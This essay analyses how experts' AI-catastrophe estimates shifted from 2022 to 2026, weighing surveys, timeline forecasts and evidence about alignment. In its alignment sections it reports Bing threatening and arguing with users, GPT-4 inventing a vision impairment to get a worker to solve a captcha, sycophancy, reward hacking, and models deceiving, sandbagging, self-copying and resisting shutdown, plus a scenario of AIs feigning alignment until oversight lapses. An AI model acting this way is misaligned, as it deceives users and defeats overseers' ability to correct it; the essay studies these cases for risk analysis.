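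The respondents in 2026 disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that it might not be a bad future. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped events. The 59 answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34% and a standard deviation of 24 points. The mean has a margin of error of about six points either way, which doesn't account for any bias in who was invited.

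The results depend a good deal on who was invited. In the 2021 poll, the five MIRI researchers gave probabilities of 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98% for the outcome in the table, far above the overall median. A critic of the 2026 survey estimated that its guests came from a cluster covering maybe 30% of thinking about AI safety, and complained that the organizers had shown them influential memos before asking for their views. An organizer replied that many had probably answered before reading any of the memos.

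High estimates may go back further. In a thread on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter quoted their own claim from September 2017 that more than 80% of specialists put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. The claim relied on private correspondence, so nobody else can check it. In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten put the average estimate among people working on alignment at about 30%, though that figure may just come from the 2021 poll. This evidence doesn't establish a trend, but ChatGPT doesn't seem to have made these researchers suddenly pessimistic.

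### What the order of events implies

Yudkowsky's despair in April 2022, Carlsmith's revision in May and Cotra's new dates in August all came before ChatGPT was released, so it can't have caused them. Earlier AI systems could have contributed, since GPT-3 had come out in 2020 and Metaculus users were moving their AGI dates sharply in spring 2022. But of the three, only Cotra gave AI progress as a reason, and she ranked it below her own corrections.

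After ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, people who already worked on AI risk changed their estimates in different directions. A safety researcher about to join the UK's AI Safety Institute lowered their estimate of catastrophe from about 30% to 25%, mainly because GPT-4 had made governments take AI seriously. A LessWrong user raised theirs after seeing ChaosGPT, a program that someone had instructed to destroy humanity, which they took as proof that a capable system can serve any goal.

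Researchers who had expected a model like GPT-4 in 2023 had already included its danger in their estimates, so those estimates could stay flat after its release even if the researchers didn't find it reassuring. Newcomers hadn't included that danger and had more reason to change theirs. The veterans' steady estimates in 2023 are therefore not evidence that Hinton and Bengio overreacted.

The five researchers' estimates were also not independent. Carlsmith thanked Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky and Soares for comments on his report, and Cotra credited Christiano with some of the ideas that changed her forecast dates. Carlsmith warned in the report that the people he talked to most about AI risk were friends and colleagues who were "heavily selected" for being worried about it.

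## Did the new models show that alignment is harder or easier?

The researchers who became more pessimistic about AI risk in 2022 mostly gave reasons unrelated to any particular chatbot. In early 2023, chatbots were widely available to examine, but people who agreed about what the chatbots had done still disagreed about whether it was good news for alignment.

An observation is evidence that alignment is hard if it is likelier to turn up when alignment is hard than when it is easy. Even strong evidence about alignment moves a catastrophe estimate less than one might think, because people could get through a hard problem or botch an easy one. Take someone who thinks hard and easy alignment are equally likely. Once advanced AI exists, they put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if alignment is hard and 2% if it is easy, which averages out to 11%. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

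| Chance of the observation if alignment is hard, compared with if it is easy | New chance that alignment is hard | New catastrophe estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as high | 75% | 15.5% |
| 1.5 times as high | 60% | 12.8% |
| The same | 50% | 11% |
| One third as high | 25% | 6.5% |

Nothing this person learns about the difficulty of alignment can push them above 20% or below 2%.

If a chatbot's bad behavior is evidence that alignment is hard, its good behavior has to count as evidence that alignment is easy. Suppose a new chatbot has a 60% chance of turning hostile if alignment is hard and a 40% chance if it is easy. If a hostile chatbot raises the estimate of catastrophe from 11% to 12.8%, a polite one has to lower it to 9.2%. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith complains that worried people often treat Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence that alignment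 is hard, but don't treat the scarcity of similar incidents as evidence that it's easy. This complaint doesn't apply to someone who only uses Bing to illustrate a view they already held, but that person didn't learn anything from Bing.

### Bing's hostile replies

Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public, and later confirmed that Bing had been running on that model (Microsoft, 2023). Testers soon posted screenshots of strange conversations, and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, collected them in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. The chatbot told a user who had posted its rules online, "My rules are more important than not harming you." When someone asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, it insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the person's phone had a virus and said they had not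 been a good user. It also declared its love for one man and argued with him when he said he loved his wife.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, gives two causes of Bing's behavior. In chats of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of what it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone. Neither explains very well why a question about film times led to a quarrel.

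Hubinger raised what he called the scary hypothesis, that Bing used a larger model than ChatGPT and that such failures are harder to remove from larger models. If so, the problem would get worse as AI improves, which is much more likely if alignment is hard. He pointed to an Anthropic paper from December 2022, in which larger models more often gave answers that expressed a wish for self-preservation. The effect was modest. According to the discussion under Hubinger's post, the models with 22 billion or more weights gave such answers about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One commenter stressed that the models were playing an assistant character in those tests, but Bing was playing one too.

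In the same discussion, the writer Gwern Branwen offered a more mundane explanation. He guessed that Microsoft had hurriedly trained Bing on sample dialogues and skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. Branwen later wrote that his guess had turned out to be right, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft the system needed more training.

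If Branwen is right that Bing ran on GPT-4 without RLHF, we can learn little from it about whether RLHF fails in larger models, and its behavior may even be evidence that RLHF works. Bing threatened people, while the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released with RLHF a month later was mostly polite. The comparison isn't clean, since Bing also fed web searches into its conversations. Bing's release is better evidence about how companies behave. Microsoft, one of the world's largest companies, released it after OpenAI, its supplier, had warned that it wasn't ready, which is a reason to worry even if alignment is easy.

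Karnofsky was also torn in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk*. His best guess was that Bing was acting out a kind of story it had seen before, and that a fix might be straightforward. But it disturbed him that no outsider could explain the behavior: "You just don't know what you just made." He expected Bing to become less weird and warned that this might falsely reassure people. By February 17, Microsoft said it had already updated the service several times (Fortune, 2023).

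Branwen doubted that any such event could settle the matter. He argued that a "warning shot" is a conclusion people draw rather than something they observe. Because nobody got hurt, the same event can look like a warning to one person and a minor bug to another.

### GPT-4's excuse, and flattery

The lie that Melanie Mitchell later looked into came from tests that the Alignment Research Center ran before GPT-4's launch. The Independent reports that the center also tested whether the model could make sensible high-level plans or carry out cyberattacks on a particular person. Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) reports that a worker hired to solve a captcha jokingly asked the model whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told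 the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the captcha.

This is weak evidence that alignment is hard. The testers wanted to find out what the model could do, and they gave it a task it would probably have failed by answering honestly. The excuse is roughly what a person in a story would say, so a model that had learned from human writing might well produce it however easy alignment is. Still, if OpenAI's training had made the model reliably honest, it would have told the truth or given up. The likelihood ratio is therefore a little above 1, and it would be higher if the model had hidden its reasoning instead of writing it out for the testers.

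Flattery is a better candidate for evidence that alignment is hard, because the worrying theory predicts it. If people reward the answers they like, a model should learn to say what people like to hear. The same Anthropic paper found that large models tend to repeat users' opinions back to them. According to commenters under Hubinger's post, the largest model did this about 75% of the time before any human-feedback training, compared with 50% by chance, and the training made little difference. If those figures are right, the models learned flattery by imitating people, and rewarding them for approval failed to remove it. But when one commenter tried to reproduce the result on OpenAI's models, some of the models with further training flattered users and none of those without it did.

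The second finding is worse, because it would mean that the method for making models behave had caused the flattery. Flattery is mildly bad news either way, but every user can see it, so developers can at least work on it. Bing's chatbot had the opposite problem and argued with its users.

### Training that worked

RLHF was the main evidence that alignment is easier. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next piece of text, then fine-tuned it with human feedback. The second stage was enough to turn a text predictor into something that usually does what its users ask.

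Carlsmith thinks it is notable how easy it has been to train models to behave well, and hard to reconcile with a simple picture of AI thinking as deeply alien. He is most impressed by how well the good behavior carries over, though imperfectly, to requests unlike those in training, which would not happen if a model had only memorized polite answers to familiar questions.

How much this should lower someone's estimate depends on what they expected from a system as capable as GPT-4. Someone who thought even a weak general-purpose AI would twist its instructions should have lowered their estimate a lot, while someone who expected only strong systems to turn dangerous had no reason to change theirs. Much of the argument in the autumn of 2023 was about which of these the pessimists had believed.

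### The case that models' grasp of values is good news

In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that the leading pessimists at MIRI should have become more hopeful.

1. To build a safe AI by giving it a goal, people have to write down a goal that captures what they value, and then get the AI to pursue it.
2. MIRI's researchers said that both parts would be hard.
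3. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. It answers openly when asked, so people can use its judgments.
4. The first part is therefore easier than MIRI said, and alignment as a whole is somewhat easier too.

For the second premise, Barnett went back to MIRI's own parables. In an essay by Yudkowsky, a person asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the Disney scene in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. Unlike the genie and the broom, GPT-4 generally does what people mean.

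Barnett suspected that MIRI had expected AI to master language only shortly before it became dangerous, too late to help with alignment. He didn't claim that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them. Some evidence supports his suspicion. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted models as good at language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and said this had changed some of their views about AI.

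One later reviewer of the post agreed with Barnett about the lesson but thought many people had already learned it from GPT-3, which came out in 2020. Those people would have had this good news before estimates supposedly rose.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope went much further in their essay "AI is easy to control", which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. MikhailSamin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, quotes its main steps while arguing against them. Belrose and Pope argue that a society's basic values can't be very complicated, because nearly everyone shares them and children learn them within a few years. They add that language models can already judge complex actions morally. Training also uses gradient descent, which adjusts every weight in the network at once to improve performance. If a network contained circuits for secret plotting, they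 say, training would tend to break them up and reuse them for something that earns a better score. They conclude that an AI should become moral before it becomes powerful, that it will then want to stay moral, and that each generation can help to control the next.

Pope still holds this view. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that he puts "pure AI doom" at less than 1%, partly because experience hasn't borne out the worst-case scenarios.

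### The reply: knowing is not caring

Soares answered Belrose and Pope in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, after only skimming their essay. He wrote that nobody had ever disputed that AI would be able to figure out what humans want. He thinks "the hard bit" is whether it will care, and he doesn't expect it to care by default.

Soares draws a comparison with evolution, which shaped animals to reproduce. Squirrels do this reliably, so an observer might conclude that they are devoted to having offspring. But humans came out of the same process and became clever enough to invent birth control, so the squirrels' behavior is no evidence of what they would do if they were smarter. Similarly, Soares thinks good behavior from a weak AI is about equally likely whether or not the system would turn on people once it could. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and on his view GPT-4's good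 behavior shouldn't have reassured anyone.

He also doubts that an AI trained to copy human thought would have human motives. If developers trained an AI to think like the mathematician John von Neumann, it might think exactly as he would if he found himself in a machine. It might decide that it isn't human, that strangers are trying to use it, and that it should work out what it wants before helping them.

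MikhailSamin explains why training might not correct this. With almost any goal, an AI that understands its situation will see that it needs a high score for now, and will get one. Training rewards the score, so it doesn't shape the AI's underlying goal.

Pope replied that Soares had misread his and Belrose's argument as a claim that models will *know* human values. They were arguing that these values are easy to build into a model's decisions, and that this happens early, before the model is capable enough to be dangerous. Pope also rejected the comparison with evolution, because he thinks birth control resulted from details of human evolution that AI training doesn't share.

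Barnett seems right about the literal-minded genie, and the parables he quotes do read like warnings about badly specified goals. But his point is limited. He describes MIRI's position, in what he calls a rough caricature, as the view that getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal is 99% of the problem and choosing the goal is 1%. Anyone who held that view could accept his whole argument and barely change their estimate. Critics also noted that a short program could phone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody considers that a partial solution to alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, since an AI system can consult a built-in model on every decision, while phoning a stranger would be far too slow. A more serious objection comes from MikhailSamin, who points out that judging a superhuman plan requires foreseeing its consequences, and GPT-4 is no better at that than people are.

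Soares's argument is strong as a warning against complacency. But if good behavior never counts as evidence, nothing a model does could show that he is wrong. Carlsmith makes a point that deserves more attention than it got, which is that evolution could never have aimed human desires directly at reproductive fitness, because early humans had no such concept. Language models have concepts like honesty and helpfulness from an early stage of training, so developers can at least aim at those. Having these concepts surely improves the odds of alignment, though a model can have them without being motivated by them.

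Belrose and Pope's 1% estimate is hard to defend even if they are right about the technology. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, replied in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* that he would still expect a catastrophic takeover even if there were an easy technical solution. He argued that somebody will want solar cells or victory in a war badly enough to build an AI that pursues that goal just as hard, and that others will build one to see what happens. Byrnes also objected that the essay treats today's language models as evidence about all future AI. If developers build something that learns continuously, as a brain does, much of that evidence does not apply. For systems trained like today's, he found many of the optimistic claims plausible, and many of the pessimistic ones too.

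### What would decide between them

Soares and Pope expect the same behavior from a weak model in ordinary use, so more polite conversations won't settle their dispute. Soares expects a model's motives to diverge from its developers' when it has a real chance to do something they wouldn't want, while Pope expects the motives to still match.

Developers can stage such chances, but a capable model may recognize that they are staged, and Soares expects it will. Good behavior in tests is therefore weaker evidence of alignment as models improve, though bad behavior is about as informative as before. A commenter on Byrnes's post describes a case in which every AI smarter than humans only pretends to be aligned. Everything would look fine until the AIs' work became too hard for people to oversee, and then the AIs would turn on them. Another commenter agrees and sees reasonable hope in using each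 generation of AI to help align the next, but wants a concrete plan before accepting that the risk is below 1%.

Researchers could also look inside the networks to see whether ideas such as honesty drive decisions. Carlsmith notes that they often find human concepts there, but they are bound to notice the ones they recognize. Soares thinks this research would eventually work, but expects developers to learn from it how to make AI more powerful before they learn how to make it safe.

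### Hardly anyone who revised an estimate cited this evidence

Almost nobody who changed their mind cited Bing's behavior, GPT-4's lie or the models' flattery as a reason. Hinton's argument about digital learning concerns how much machines can know, not whether people can control them. Bengio learned about the difficulty of control from reading. Carlsmith and Cotra revised their estimates before any of these episodes, and none of Samotsvety's three reasons for moving its AGI dates was about alignment. The closest case is the LessWrong user who raised an estimate after seeing ChaosGPT, but a person had told that program to destroy humanity. In surveys of researchers more widely, answers about the difficulty of alignment hardly changed between 2022 and 2023.

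The new models gave slightly more evidence that alignment is easier than that it is harder. Ord counted language models' knowledge of human values as a reason for lower risk, though he found no clear direction overall. It is difficult to find anyone prominent who said that evidence about alignment was the main cause of rising estimates in 2023, so it probably wasn't.

### How the 2023 readings look now

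Carlsmith reviewed the later evidence after Yudkowsky and Soares published their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By then researchers had seen models deceive people, try to copy themselves beyond their developers' control, underperform on purpose and resist being shut down.

GPT-4's lie looks more significant in this light than it did at the time. Carlsmith finds that some models misbehave just to complete their task, as GPT-4 did when it lied to the worker. Others act on goals like helpfulness or harmlessness, switch between recognizable characters, or perhaps have some drive to survive. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal of its own, the scenario Yudkowsky and Soares fear most, but he added that this could change fast.

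Hubinger's scary hypothesis, that the flaw grows with model size, has held up less well. Models have become far more capable since Bing, and public outbursts like Bing's have stayed rare enough for Carlsmith to count their absence as evidence. But Branwen reported in 2024 that Bing-like characters kept appearing in newer models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, possibly because those models had trained on web pages about Bing. That fits Karnofsky's guess about acting out a story better than it fits Hubinger's hypothesis.

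Barnett predicted that near-future systems wouldn't fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron, and he has mostly been right about ordinary requests. But developers now struggle with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the work the score was supposed to measure. This resembles the broom's failure, except that the broom didn't know any better. A model that can explain what its user wanted and games the score anyway is a small example of knowing without caring, which is evidence for Soares's view.

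It doesn't count for much, because the same models follow instructions well enough for people to give them long and valuable tasks. Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, and hopes that systems about this reliable could do much of the remaining alignment research. But some of the reasoning that models produced in tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI, struck him as creepy. It seems "extremely dangerous" to him to rely on smarter-than-human systems with motives like that to turn down chances at power.

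## Did shorter timelines raise the estimates?

Many of the people who changed their minds mentioned timelines, and few mentioned alignment. Researchers moved their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 13 years earlier between two surveys, Metaculus users moved theirs for weak AGI nearly 17 years earlier, and Cotra moved hers about ten years earlier. 80,000 Hours reviewed forecasts from five types of expert and found that every group had shortened its timelines in recent years, though none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable. How much these changes should have raised anyone's estimate of catastrophe can largely be calculated.

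### How dates affect risk

The chance of a catastrophe by some deadline is the product of two probabilities:

risk by the deadline = chance that advanced AI arrives by then × conditional risk

Suppose someone puts conditional risk at 6% and never changes that figure, but comes to expect AI sooner:

| Deadline | Chance of arrival: before | Chance of arrival: after | Risk: before | Risk: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
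| 2100 | 80% | 92% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| 2040 | 25% | 45% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The risk by 2040 nearly doubles, while the risk by 2100 hardly changes and can't exceed 6% however soon AI arrives. An estimate's deadline therefore matters a great deal, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that many experts don't give one.

An AI system that arrives in 2039 might not cause a catastrophe until 2045, so "conditional risk" in the formula has to mean the chance that the catastrophe also happens before the deadline. Earlier arrival leaves more time for that. This matters most for people who expect a long delay between powerful AI and disaster, as many of the skeptics in the 2023 forecasting study did.

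Metaculus forecasts of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 doubled from 3.06% to 6.16% between June 2022 and September 2023. Shorter timelines alone could have doubled the estimate only if forecasters had initially given advanced AI a 50% chance or less of arriving by 2100. But in April 2022 the site's forecast for strong AGI already implied a 75% chance by 2067. Increasing that chance to 100% would have raised the catastrophe estimate from 3.06% to about 4.1%, which accounts for a third of the recorded increase. This suggests that most of the increase had other causes, although the check is rough because different people answered the two questions.

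### Less time to prepare

Earlier arrival could also make AI more dangerous. Researchers would have fewer years to work on alignment, and governments fewer years to write and enforce rules. Someone who believes this doesn't have a single conditional risk, but a higher one for early dates than for late ones. Take a person who sees a 10% risk if advanced AI arrives by 2040 and a 5% risk if it arrives between 2040 and 2100, and who then shortens their timeline as in the example above:

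| | Arrives by 2040 | Arrives 2040–2100 | Risk by 2100 | Average conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25% | 55% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| After | 45% | 47% | 6.9% | 7.4% |

The risk by 2100 now rises by 30%, twice as much as when conditional risk was fixed. The person has only moved probability from safer years to more dangerous ones, without changing their mind about how dangerous AI would be in any given year.

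Early arrival may also be safer. If chips are scarce when developers build the first human-level system, they can run only a limited number of copies. Twenty years later there might be enough spare computing power to run millions, and the system could improve before anyone had time to react. AI that arrives soon will also probably resemble today's language models, which researchers have studied closely and whose written reasoning people can read. A later system might have an unfamiliar design. If the two risks in the example are swapped, so that early arrival carries a 5% risk and late arrival 10%, shorter timelines lower the average conditional risk from 8.4% to 7.6% and raise the risk by 2100 only from 6.8% to 7%.

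The argument about chips depends on why AI arrives early. If it comes sooner because companies are buying far more chips, the world may have as much computing power in 2030 as people once expected in 2040, which would remove the advantage. The argument about familiar systems seems stronger, but familiarity helps only if researchers have time to use what they know.

### What the researcher surveys could and couldn't detect

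The questions in the surveys by Grace and colleagues were badly suited to detecting the effect of earlier dates, so the flat 5% is weak evidence that dates don't matter much. In both years, the "extremely bad" question was conditional on HLMI existing, and the two repeated extinction questions had no deadline. A researcher who moved their HLMI forecast from 2060 to 2047 therefore had little reason to change any of these answers unless the earlier date made the technology itself seem more dangerous.

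The surveys therefore mainly test whether researchers thought the lost time raised conditional risk. There is no sign that they did, since the average answer to the two extinction questions barely moved and the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell. But the surveys aren't precise enough to rule out a modest effect. In the example where early arrival is more dangerous, the average conditional risk rises by about 13%. A similar rise would add about two percentage points to a mean of 16%, which is less than the margin of error of about three points for the combined result of the two extinction questions.

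Other answers suggest that respondents didn't see speed as the main danger. Grace's team asked respondents what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 16% chose "much faster" while 5% chose "much slower".

Differences between regions, however, are weak evidence that shorter timelines go with higher estimates. In 2023, respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Their median on the extinction questions was 10%, compared with 5% for people who had studied in North America or Europe. But on the question that assumed HLMI, the median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in every region. People from different regions may also disagree about AI for reasons unrelated to dates, and because so many answers are 5% or 10%, a fairly small difference in opinion can double a median.

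The extinction question with a 100-year deadline, new in 2023, could in principle have shown a direct effect of earlier dates, but there was no 2022 result to compare. Even with one, the effect might have been too small to detect. Suppose the chance of HLMI within a century had risen from 70% to 80% and conditional risk had stayed the same. The mean was 14.4% in 2023, so it would have been 12.6% in 2022. If about 150 people had answered the question in 2022, as with the other extinction questions, the difference of 1.8 points would have been less than one standard error. A deadline of 2040 would have been a much better test.

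### A panel that answers more than once

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel makes changes in forecasts easier to see because many of the same people answer successive surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts, of whom 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in industry and 68 are economists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

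The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the eighth survey, Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

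The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. Assuming it happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance before 2039 and a 75% chance before 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The 2050 date already assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the experts' dates by their 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so even odds come only in the late 2050s. (These are products of medians, so they are approximate.)

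Wave 8 was the first time the panel had answered this question, so the answers can't show whether the AGI date has moved. The update in the title is to the panel's forecast of how important AI will be by 2040, first made in the summer of 2025. Panelists used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. A level 7 technology is the most important of its decade, like credit cards; level 8, of its century, like electricity; and level 9, of its millennium, like agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

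| Average expected level by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

These averages cover only people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters, so a change in who took part can't explain the shift. But about three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

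The superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did. In the 2022 tournament they had generally expected slower progress than the experts, but on one coding question they now expect faster progress. The median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, and the median expert expects this in 2030. None of these forecasts measures danger, because a technology as important as agriculture could be very good for people.

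### Catastrophe in a fast world and a slow one

The institute asked about danger in Wave 9, from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The outcome was a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panelists estimated its probability under different scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports these medians for experts:

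| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The ratio is largest for the nearest deadline, as expected from the formula. But risk by 2100 is still five times as high, which is a lot to attribute to a difference in dates.

To see how much timing could explain, suppose the slow scenario is the rapid one delayed. If risk in the rapid scenario rises evenly between the figures for 2030 and 2050, it passes 2% in about 2035. Risk in the slow scenario doesn't reach 2% until 2100, so the delay would have to be about 65 years. The panel's AGI dates suggest a shorter delay. Suppose AGI in the slow scenario has a 75% chance of arriving in 2065, 35 years later than in the rapid scenario, and otherwise doesn't arrive this century. The slow scenario's risk by 2100 would then be about 4.9%, which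 is 75% of the rapid scenario's risk of about 6.5% by 2065.

On these assumptions, later dates explain about five of the eight points between 10% and 2%. A delay alone would lower the estimate to about 5%, and the panel's 2% for the slow scenario is less than half that. A longer delay would explain more of the gap, so this split is only rough, but a delay alone is unlikely to explain all of it.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. The panel also forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, so governments might have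 little experience of restricting releases by then. But rapid progress might also alarm them into acting sooner. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, though this didn't count toward the forecast question because the models had already been released.

The scenarios differ in AI capability as well as speed. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. Someone who gives the rapid scenario a higher risk may be reacting to what AI can do rather than how quickly it improved, and the comparison can't separate the two. A cleaner design would describe the same final system in each scenario and vary only the year it arrives.

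Estimates of ordinary harms depended much less on how fast AI progressed. The median expert expected reported cybercrime losses of $46 billion in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress, an increase of about half. Killing a tenth of humanity probably requires much more capable AI than fraud, which needs only a competent assistant.

Panelists disagreed about whether AI could kill that many people before anyone stopped it. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would happen by 2035. In the rapid scenario, the powerful systems could easily arrive before such a warning.

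The panel's figures don't show that experts have become more worried since 2022. In the tournament that year, the AI experts gave a similar catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050 and 12% by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. The new panel's estimates reach about that level only in the rapid scenario. But many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism, and the new panel is a broader group, so the difference may be due entirely to who was surveyed.

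### The dispute over the scenario question

To get the panel's overall estimate, one would multiply the risk in each scenario by its probability and add the results. In November 2025, the institute published probabilities from the panel's first survey that appeared suitable. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

Readers on a web forum pointed out that the institute hadn't asked for those probabilities. It had asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made. A forecast of how people will vote is not a probability that something will happen. Imagine a panelist who sees a 20% chance of rapid progress and expects 85% of colleagues to recognize it if it occurs, but 10% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. Their average expected vote share is

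0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10% = 25%

Another panelist might be certain that progress will be moderate and that a quarter of the panel will still call it rapid. Both panelists would answer 25%, though the first gives rapid progress a 20% chance and this one gives it none.

The readers also objected that the report had left out the words "best match". Panelists had to choose among three scenarios, so one who chose "rapid" didn't necessarily expect everything in it to come true. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, since the scenarios filled several pages.

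The institute chose this wording so that it could score the forecasts for accuracy. People in 2030 may well disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. That is a good reason to ask the question, but not to report the answers as probabilities. The institute accepted the correction, and its report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

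Another complaint was that the slow scenario was very ambitious, which could have made the other two seem more normal than they were. It included AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. An employee of the institute replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Later evidence favors that reply, at least for software. By May 2026, the testing organization METR had estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks that take people about three hours with 80% reliability.

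Because of this dispute, the 23% and 28% can't be used to combine the Wave 9 risk estimates. The dispute doesn't undermine the estimates themselves, because panelists took each scenario as given. The AGI question in Wave 8 also relied on the panel's future opinion, but panelists answered it with a probability, which avoids the main confusion.

Wave 9's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much a change in timelines should change the risk, even without agreement on how likely each scenario is. Someone who accepts the figures and moves ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one should raise their estimate of catastrophe by 2100 by 0.8 percentage points.

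### Timelines in late 2026

The panel's dates may already be too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were generally a little too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was more optimistic than most of the panel's, but AI reached 94% by September. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

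The errors were largest in mathematics. Todd reports that, in the partial results released from the 2024 researcher survey, the median date for AI solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, compared with about 2050 in the 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of the panel's experts gave only a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

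Eli Lifland, who collected Samotsvety's forecasts in 2022, now works at the AI Futures Project. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Before this update, the earliest forecast among them was Daniel Kokotajlo's, which gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

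Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. They take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given such a speedup by November less than a 4% chance. That is a strong reason to expect AI sooner, but also a reason for caution, because the new forecast relies partly on the same model, now adjusted to match METR's estimate. That estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Several simpler extrapolations also point to 2027 or 2028, though they share some of the same data.

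These dates are decades earlier than the panel's, and definitions don't explain the gap, because AI that can automate all white-collar work would have to do at least roughly what the panel's AGI does. Part of the gap may come from the panel's requirement that a majority of its members agree AGI exists, and part from the panel having answered six months before the METR report. The rest is probably disagreement about how much AI will speed up its own development.

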